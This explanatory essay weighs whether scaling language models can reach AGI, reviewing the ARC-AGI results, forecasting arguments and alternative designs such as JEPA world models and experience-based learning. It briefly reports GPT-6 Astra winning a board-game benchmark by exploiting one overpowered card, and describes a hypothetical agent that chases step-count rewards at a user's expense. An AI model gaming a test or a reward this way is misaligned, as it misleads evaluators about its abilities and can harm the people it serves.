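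These companies need investors to believe that their methods will continue to work, so outside assessments carry more weight. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Even if no bottleneck appears in that time, progress could still stall before AGI.

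### One or two missing discoveries

Demis Hassabis is the clearest example of the middle position. He told Kantrowitz that he expects large models to be a key part of AGI but guesses that one or two big innovations are still missing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped show the power of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2025 he was calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). He still expects researchers to need very large computers, but he thinks they also need better ideas about what to run on them.

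Sam Altman made a similar remark in early 2026. He said he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network for handling text. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI requires such a discovery. But in the remarks Marcus quotes, Altman said only that a better architecture probably exists and that he would look for it with AI's help. He could believe that and still think the current architecture would reach AGI, but more slowly. Marcus makes a stronger point when he contrasts the remark with Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI.

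The best evidence for this middle position is that recent progress has depended on a new method. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Laboratories have put much of their effort into reasoning models, so other models may have improved more slowly partly because they received less attention. Even so, if the field needed one new method to keep up its pace, it could well need another.

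### The defects that critics allege

Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He, Marcus and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, are three of the most prominent critics. Their criticisms differ, but all three think the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of computing power.

One complaint is that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it cannot learn from its work the way a new employee does. An employee who makes a mistake can avoid it the next day and still remember the lesson a year later.

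Critics also object to how much experience the systems need. Transformer's writer qualified for a Florida driving licence after 50 supervised hours at the wheel. The AI that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes strange mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager starts driving lessons with more than a decade of practice at seeing and moving, and because Waymo's system isn't a language model. But the gap is so large that the teenager's head start probably doesn't explain all of it.

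LeCun's main objection is that a system trained to predict the next word lacks a world model, so it cannot work out the effects of an action before taking it and cannot plan reliably. Predicting that "broke" often follows "the glass fell and" is different from working out whether a particular glass will break when it lands on carpet. Even so, LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and might take much longer.

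Marcus says neural networks fail when a task differs from their training examples, a problem he says he wrote about in 1998. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London, he gave examples such as image generators that draw five hands when asked for three. He also compared scaling laws to Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Both are trends people noticed in data, and such trends can stop.

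Chollet made a related criticism in 2024, when he launched a prize for beating his test. He told The Decoder, in *1 million ARC prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, that systems like GPT-4o essentially memorise millions of patterns and apply them, which works well "until you introduce any amount of novelty". For Chollet, intelligence is the ability to work out what to do without a memorised solution. He has done more than most critics to make his objection testable, so his tests are a good way to check it.

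### What the ARC tests have found

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. The rules use only basic ideas such as shape, number and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much.

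AI systems scored below 20% on the first version of the ARC tests until 2024. By early 2026 the best had passed 96%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 82 approaches to the tests.

The tasks in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, have rules that combine several steps. Near the end of that year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had the highest score of the commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 a task. A panel of people can solve every task, but the average test-taker scored 60%.

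*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 competition, which tightly limited computing power, was 24%. Vahdati and colleagues think the drop in scores between the first and second versions of the ARC benchmark suggests a fundamental limit. They say that scores fall by a factor of two to three for every kind of system, and that leading models narrow the gap only by spending vastly more. But in their own figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think's score fell only from about 96% to 84.6%, and its cost per task did not quite double. The drop looks more like a feature of small, cheap systems than a limit on every approach.

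ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and learn how the game behaves. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, so a player who wins through long trial and error scores low. When the full test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100%, meaning that people could solve every game, and that the best AI scored 0.26%. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

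In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
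|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history once it got too long, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

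ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness lets a model use this kind of memory. The organisation still considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies, because it gives every model the same simple interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. OpenAI argues that testing with the memory features on better matches real use, because it trains its models with them on and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Both conditions are reasonable, as long as scores from one aren't compared with scores from the other. Many news reports made that mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it, as TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

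That headline is too strong, because better memory and the better model both made a large difference. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between one model and the next. With OpenAI's own memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, while Astra came close to 100% with similar help.

### Which predictions failed

ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, since even an AI that could finish a game might have to explore far more. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now says its expectation was wrong for leading models but still holds for brute-force methods.

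The evidence also counts against Chollet's 2024 charge, at least as a claim about all language models. Memorised answers can't easily explain success in unpublished games whose rules a player has to discover. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes look much like the model of cause and effect that LeCun said was missing, though the games' worlds are very small. However, Vahdati and colleagues note that a higher score within one version of ARC can reflect tuning to the benchmark as well as better reasoning. They also wrote in early 2026 that interactive learning "remained unsolved", but about six months later this was no longer true of these games.

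Marcus's record is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed when it came out in August 2025. But he also said in a lecture that autumn that scaling had begun to fade, and the Epoch index shows no sign of this. Its best score rose from about 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the trend has stayed close to a straight line. His narrower claim, that making models bigger would not be enough on its own, has not been refuted, because laboratories did more than make models bigger.

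Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's problem set. This is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat familiar arguments. It is less relevant to the other criticisms, because a maths problem contains everything the solver needs and has an answer that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on problems of this kind.

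Learning on the job is where the critics' case remains strongest. Epoch AI tests it with Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based board game too obscure for models to have memorised. As Epoch AI explains in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the game repeatedly and can write itself notes between attempts. A person would normally get better, but in July 2026 the researchers saw little evidence that models did (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*).

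By October, GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly on more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Spotting that card took some skill, but it doesn't show steady improvement with practice, which the test is meant to measure. Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known card game, winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

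The other remaining defects are harder to measure. Astra needed little experience of each ARC game, but it was first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its critics can fairly say that it learns efficiently only in a test. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize warned in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas OpenAI's standard is economic.

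### When is it still scaling?

Part of the dispute is over what counts as scaling, and reasoning models are the best example. Their developers use the same kind of network as before but spend much more computation on reinforcement learning and on each answer. If this counts as scaling, then scaling has kept working and the sceptics were wrong. The sceptics were right that something was missing if it counts as a new method, though the laboratories found it within a couple of years.

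Informed people describe the same change as either a new paradigm or an improvement to existing methods. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the jump in scores on the first ARC test to a "paradigm shift" away from massive pretraining. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists step-by-step reasoning among the few landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. The scaling maximalists that Sarma and colleagues describe would probably call it an algorithmic improvement that let developers make better use of computing power.

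The timing of the speedup doesn't settle the question either. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It links this loosely to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but the first reasoning models came out five months later. Either other improvements had already begun to speed up progress or the estimated date is imprecise.

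The same trouble arises with the software around a model. Chollet and colleagues describe the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of the 2025 competition. In a refinement loop, a program proposes an answer, checks it against feedback and tries again, often many times for a single puzzle. Poetiq's system did this with another company's model. Someone could call the system a new kind of AI or a better way of using the old kind, and its performance would not show which description was correct.

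The definition of "scaling" matters for forecasts. If it includes any method that a laboratory might add later, the prediction that "scaling will be enough" can hardly fail. A sceptic who calls each successful addition a new paradigm is equally hard to prove wrong. Questions about specific changes are more useful. Can developers keep the weights fixed after release and rely on notes and long conversations, or must the network itself go on learning? Can they keep training mainly on human text? People who disagree about the word "scaling" can give different answers to these questions, and experiments could show who is right.

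### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander argues that AGI need not be a long way off even if it needs a new paradigm, though many people who think it needs one infer that it must be. The field went from the transformer to today's models in nine years, and he asks how long it should expect to wait for another idea as important.

He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose the transformer's reign will have some total length, and that we are looking at it from a random moment within that period. Then the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If t years have passed, the remaining wait is longer than s years only when that fraction is smaller than t/(t + s). Because every fraction is equally likely, this is also the probability:

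P(wait longer than s years) = t / (t + s)

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that the new idea arrives within three years. If AGI needs a change as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then t is 16, and that change has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

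| Years from 2026 | Chance of an idea as big as the transformer (t = 9) | Chance of an idea as big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 27 | 75% | 63% |
| 81 | 90% | 84% |

Alexander also gives the even-odds waits of nine and sixteen years, but he rests his argument on the 25% chances. That is fair, because he wants to show that a sceptic about language models shouldn't dismiss the possibility of AGI in the next few years. But the rule that gives even odds of waiting until after 2035 also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The rule is a reason to take an early date seriously, but it doesn't make one the most likely outcome.

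The rule's estimate also depends heavily on which discovery you count from. If step-by-step reasoning in 2024 was a big enough advance, then t is 2 and there is a 25% chance of another within eight months. If neural networks are the mistake, you count from the 1950s and the 25% point is more than 20 years away. Alexander thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one. People who disagree with him about how much has to change will use a different t in the same formula.

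His own list of landmarks offers a rough check of the rule, because it has a gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have given even odds of a new landmark by 1985, but the wait lasted another 34 years. The rule gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this single case doesn't refute it. The later gaps are much shorter, at seven, five and two years. Discoveries may be speeding up, or people may remember recent advances in more detail and count smaller ones.

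The assumption that people are asking at a random moment is also doubtful. They are asking about a successor to the transformer now because some think it is nearing its limits, or because so much money depends on the answer. A simpler assumption is that big ideas arrive at a steady average rate, regardless of how long ago the last one came. At one every nine years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 28%, close to Alexander's figure. At one every 43 years, the longest gap on his list, the chance is 7%. The estimate therefore depends more on how often such ideas arrive than on the formula, and a handful of past cases can't establish that rate.

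The next big idea may also not be the one AGI needs. A new architecture could make models much cheaper to train without improving their ability to learn on the job. Hassabis guessed that "one or two" innovations would be needed, and the number matters. If suitable ideas arrive once every nine years on average, the chance of getting two within three years is only about 4%.

Alexander answers two other objections. The first is that researchers have already found the easy ideas. He replies that in practice the field's growth has tended to offset this, because more people are looking, and that AI systems will soon help with the search. He therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. The second objection is that a new idea takes years to develop, since five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He replies that laboratories spent most of that time scaling up and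 now have the computers ready.

The second reply is weaker than the first. It works best for an architecture that can use the same chips and text. A system that learned from its own experience, as Sutton wants, would need a source of that experience, and some of it might be impossible to speed up.

Alexander's argument also has some internal tension. He says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, the search for a successor could go slowly until it becomes urgent. He expects that when progress stalls, laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have and then resume progress. That could happen, but only if one of those proposals works. Some researchers have left large companies to start their own firms, which is evidence that somebody is looking for a successor in the meantime.

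### What result would settle it

A perfect score on another fixed set of puzzles probably wouldn't settle the dispute, because there has already been one on ARC-AGI-3 and both sides have fit that result into their existing views. The most informative test would measure learning over time. Researchers could give a model a series of unfamiliar jobs, each lasting several weeks, and compare it with capable people who were new to the same work. Some of the jobs should have results that can't be scored automatically. The researchers would measure how much the model and the people improved for a given amount of experience, and whether the model retained what it had learned after a month away from the work.

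If a model made with pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning kept up with people in a wide range of such jobs, the claim that current methods cannot reach AGI would be false. LeCun and Marcus might still prefer another design because it was cheaper or safer, but they could no longer say it was necessary.

A poor result would be less decisive, since supporters of scaling could always say that a larger model might pass. It would count for more if the learning curves stayed flat through several large increases in computing power, and even more if a different design then learned the same jobs from far less experience. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a current method. If a laboratory passed the test by letting an otherwise ordinary language model update its weights as it worked, Amodei's supporters could call that an improvement to scaling, and Hassabis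 could call it one of his missing innovations.

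## Which other designs researchers propose

Researchers have proposed several designs for developers who conclude that current methods can't plan or can't learn from their own work, and some of these researchers have started companies to develop their designs. Most of the researchers also build small systems, test them and revise them, so they disagree with the largest laboratories mainly about what to build. The clearest exceptions are those working on cognitive architectures and whole brain emulation, because they may learn very little from a half-finished system.

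### World models that predict representations

Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only a representation of the missing part of an image or video. The representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from the image or video. LeCun wants these numbers to capture the predictable parts of a scene and leave out the rest, much as someone who watches a ball roll behind a sofa expects it to come out the other side without picturing every thread of the carpet. A program that generates video has to fill in both the ball's path and the carpet. LeCun hopes that systems will use JEPA's predictions to plan, which he thinks language models can't do reliably.

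*From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) divides a typical JEPA into three parts. A context encoder turns the visible part of the input into a representation, a target encoder does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor estimates the second representation from the first. The training program measures the estimate's error, called the loss, for example by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the predictor produces (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) and the target is (0.3, 0.7, −0.4), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3.

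With this training, the predictor would always be right if both encoders produced zeros for every video, but the representation would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to train only the context encoder and the predictor, and set the target encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the context encoder's. A newer method, SIGReg, penalises the network when its representations don't follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

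The best-known trial on real robots comes from Meta, where LeCun then worked. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with patches removed. They then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm moved. Given the current camera image and a possible movement, this predictor estimates the representation of the next image. The robot uses it to plan in four steps:

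1. The encoder computes representations of the current view and of a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place.
2. The program samples 800 possible movements, and the predictor estimates the result of each.
3. The program keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats the process ten times.
4. The arm makes the movement that the search settled on, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

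The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
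| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Most of the gaps between the two systems are too large to be chance, but the smaller differences within a column mean little. The researchers also tested Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video. It took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

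The researchers did some of the planning in advance. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot two photographs as intermediate goals, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. Without these goals, the robot would have to plan much further ahead. Assran and colleagues explain that prediction errors would then build up and the number of possible plans would grow exponentially. The researchers also moved the camera around until they found a position that worked.

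LeCun's intended solution is to stack several JEPAs. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), the lower levels would make detailed short-term predictions, while the higher levels would look further ahead in less detail and break big tasks into smaller ones. So far, researchers have made more progress on searching efficiently. In *LeWAM* (2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues trained a small JEPA that also learns which actions are plausible, so its search starts from sensible plans. In ten simulated environments, it reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA. Most of these tests placed the goal 25 steps away. When the researchers moved it to 100 steps away in four of the tasks, the success rate fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for the earlier model.

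These researchers also lack a good way to measure their progress. Developers of language models can compare training losses because the loss is always based on the probability of the next token. But each JEPA learns its own representation, so a network could halve its error just by halving all the numbers in that representation. Even a fair measure of error may not help much. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds that a model can be good at predicting the next step and still be bad at planning, which depends on long chains of predictions in unfamiliar situations. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a shared testing platform, also finds that prediction error is only weakly linked to success, and that success drops sharply for most models after mild changes to how a scene looks.

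In May 2026 LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero also proved that, under certain conditions, a JEPA trained with SIGReg recovers the true variables underlying its input, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that those variables must follow a bell-shaped distribution and the training data must cover the possibilities evenly. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When the data covered the joint angles evenly, the network's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the figure never passed 50%. This is a problem for a robot meant to learn while it works, because its experience narrows as it gets better at a job.

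The proof explains when one part of the design works, and the group is building without waiting for a complete theory. Its experiments test parts of a whole architecture that LeCun sketched in a 2022 position paper, but the work is as incremental as anything at OpenAI. Assran and colleagues improved their video model by adding more videos, then adding parameters, then training for longer, and finally using longer clips at higher resolution. Average accuracy on six tests rose by 1.0, 1.5 and 0.8 points after the first three changes, and by 4.0 points in all. LeCun is happy to scale up his group's video models, though he objects to relying on bigger language models to reach AGI.

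LeCun also argues that his design would be safer. He told Newsweek that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*). This is true of the search program in a narrow sense, since it picks whatever movement brings the predicted result closest to the goal. But if the representation left out a glass beside the cup, the program would not count knocking it over against a movement. LeCun's wider design includes penalties that act as guardrails, but somebody has to specify those correctly too.

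### What the money shows

Investors have put a lot of money into world models. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. Members of its team had published VL-JEPA, a model that handles images and text, in December 2025. It roughly matched slightly larger models with about a third as many decoding operations, which is a useful efficiency gain but doesn't obviously bring AGI closer.

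AMI Labs chief executive Alexandre LeBrun says the company is starting with fundamental research and won't release a product within three months, as a typical start-up would. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that he also predicted every company would call itself a world model company within six months to raise money.

The label already covers designs that LeCun rejects. PAN 2, an open-source model from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts a change in an internal representation and then turns the result back into video. Its developers say this lets people check the prediction against what happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). The Californian company Odyssey, which raised $310 million in June 2026, generates scenes that a user can explore. It reported 66.1 points on a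 test of physical understanding, but Inc. Russia found that this score came from a single run, though the test's rules require four, and that software had picked one of eight videos for each task. Without this selection, Odyssey averaged 63.37 over four runs.

### Learning from experience

A world model predicts what an action will do, but an agent also has to learn which results are worth having. Richard Sutton wants it to learn this from the consequences of its own actions. He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, set out the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agent would have one long stream of experience, whereas a chatbot has many separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of its answers. It could also develop ways of reasoning that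 no human uses. Silver and Sutton argue that human data can't teach a system what people haven't discovered, and that the data an agent gets from its own experience improves as the agent does.

Much of this work builds on temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. Transformer notes that this was years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. The agent keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward it can expect from its current situation. After each action it receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation with its own estimate V′, and corrects the old estimate:

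new V = V + α(r + γV′ − V)

α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. Suppose an agent expects a total of 10 points, earns 2, and reaches a situation where it expects 12 more. With γ = 1, the new total is 2 + 12 = 14, so its estimate was 4 too low. With α = 0.1, the agent raises the estimate from 10 to 10.4. It can learn this way after every action, without waiting for the game to end or for a person to give it the right answer.

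Games provided the first strong results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the leading programs in each. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, applied the idea to mathematics. Silver and Sutton report that it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored as well as a silver medallist. AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. It needed up to three days for some of the contest problems, while the students had nine hours for the whole exam.

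Games and formal proofs have exact rules and can be scored easily and reliably. Elsewhere, an agent can earn a reward without doing what people wanted. For example, an agent that earns points for its user's daily steps might encourage someone with a broken ankle to keep walking. Experience also takes time, because nobody can speed up a patient's recovery or a school year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to step in if agents acted on their own for long periods.

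Neural networks also get worse at learning if their training never stops. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler linear model. The researchers largely fixed the problem by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units. This removes one obstacle to learning on the job, though these tasks were far simpler than a real job.

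Sutton's group in Alberta follows a twelve-step plan, the Alberta Plan (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. It starts with a learner that updates continually but uses features it is given. The next steps add the ability to find features, predict, act and plan, and the later steps combine these abilities into prototype AI systems. This incremental path is slower than the one the large laboratories follow, because its early systems are too simple to sell.

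Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the same idea. The move shows his confidence, but the evidence still comes mainly from games and mathematics. The large laboratories have also adopted part of the approach by using reinforcement learning to train their reasoning models. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think data from an agent's own interactions could make up for a shortage of human text. Sutton would go further and let the agent keep learning after release.

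### Searching for a program

Gary Marcus and François Chollet want to build neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. Networks are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, while a rule such as "reflect the picture from left to right" works exactly, however large or unfamiliar the picture is. In program synthesis, one branch of this work, a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples.

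One possible puzzle uses a two-by-two grid. In the first example, a red square in the top left becomes a blue square in the top right. In the second, a red square in the top right becomes a blue square in the top left. The computer can use three operations: mirror the grid from left to right, rotate it a quarter-turn clockwise, or recolour red as blue.

It starts with one-step programs. In the first example, mirroring and rotating each move the square to the correct place but leave it red, and recolouring doesn't move it. Four of the nine two-step programs fit the first example.

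| Program | Result on example 1 | Result on example 2 | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, then recolour | Blue, top right | Blue, top left | Yes |
| Recolour, then mirror | Blue, top right | Blue, top left | Yes |
| Rotate, then recolour | Blue, top right | Blue, bottom right | No |
| Recolour, then rotate | Blue, top right | Blue, bottom right | No |

The second example rules out rotation. The two remaining programs always give the same result, so the computer can apply either to a new grid. If the new grid has a red square in the bottom left, the answer is a blue square in the bottom right. The computer has learned the rule from two examples, and a person can read and check it.

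The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a trillion programs of six steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search towards promising programs, and in 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to work on this. Language models can already guide the search to some extent. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write around 8,000 programs for each puzzle in the first ARC test and kept the ones that fitted the examples. He solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than the model could solve by answering directly.

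AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, provides some of the best evidence for combining neural networks with rule-based programs. A program of fixed rules works out everything that follows from a geometry diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, a neural network suggests a new point or line to add. The combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the rules alone solved 14. Removing one part of a system and measuring the difference, as the researchers did here, is a standard experiment in the field.

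This advantage didn't last long in mathematics competitions. In 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad by writing ordinary proofs, without a separate symbolic program. Someone also has to choose a hybrid's basic operations. The puzzle above was easy because the list included mirroring. Without mirroring, or some way to build it, a computer would never have found the rule. In his bitter lesson, Sutton warns against building in this kind of human knowledge.

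Marcus thinks current products have proved him right. He argued in 2025 that a language model that writes and runs code to get an answer is already neurosymbolic, because code consists of symbols that follow exact rules. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that the leading laboratories also build neurosymbolic AI. They would then disagree with him about how much of the system should consist of symbols, and whether people should design that part or let the network learn when to use it.

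### Evolution and teams of agents

Evolutionary search relies on trial and error more than any other route. A program makes many variants of a design, scores them, keeps the best and changes those again. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models suggest changes that are far better than random mutations. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method that researchers had built on.

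AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score for every candidate, and nobody has one for general intelligence. Evolving a mind from scratch could also take an enormous amount of computation. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems performed around 10⁴¹ operations over the course of their evolution. That is more than 10¹⁷ times as many as DeepMind used to train Gopher. Researchers therefore use evolutionary methods mostly to improve parts of systems built in other ways.

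Another proposal is to reach AGI with a team of specialised agents. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single model has to compromise between tasks. For example, if two tasks have losses w² and (w − 2)², where w is a model's only weight, two specialists could set w to 0 and 2 and each have zero loss. One model doing both tasks has its lowest average loss at w = 1, where its loss on each task is 1.

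The same researchers calculate how much data each approach needs. For a problem with D dimensions, they assume a single model's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes 2ᴰ times as much data, or about a million times as much with 20 dimensions. If a team can split the problem into parts with no more than five dimensions each, it needs only 32 times as much.

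This result depends heavily on the assumptions that each task reaches the right agent with almost no errors and that the single model can't discover the simpler parts for itself. But real networks have billions of weights, so they can use different ones for different tasks, and many already contain "experts" that switch on for some inputs and off for others. Liao and colleagues cite coding assistants as early examples of their design, but they argue for teams mainly from derivation, while most supporters of rival designs cite experiments.

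Long chains of work add another difficulty. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, calculate that if each of six steps has a 90% chance of working, all six succeed 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 80% per step, that falls to 26%. They assume that steps fail independently and that nobody retries, so an agent that checks its work could do better. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba and recommend commercial supply platforms, which are Alibaba's business, as a good environment for agents. Genewein and colleagues also take teams of agents seriously, but as a way to go beyond AGI once it exists.

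### Building the whole mind at once

In his 1973 paper "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win," Allen Newell, who also called each new AI program an experiment, argued that psychologists' small experiments were settling one narrow question after another without adding up to a theory of the mind. One of his remedies was to build a single system that could do many tasks with the same mechanisms. In the early 1980s he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on such a system, Soar, which Laird's group still develops.

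Soar is a cognitive architecture, an arrangement of memory, decision-making and learning that stays the same from task to task. It keeps a description of the current situation in working memory. Rules that match the situation suggest possible actions, and other rules choose between them. If the rules don't single out one action, Soar treats the choice as a new problem to solve. For example, a robot running Soar might reach a junction with a low battery and no rule for which way to go. It works through where each corridor leads, finds that the left one goes to the charger, and saves a new rule for next time. Soar therefore learns as it works, which a language model with frozen weights cannot do.

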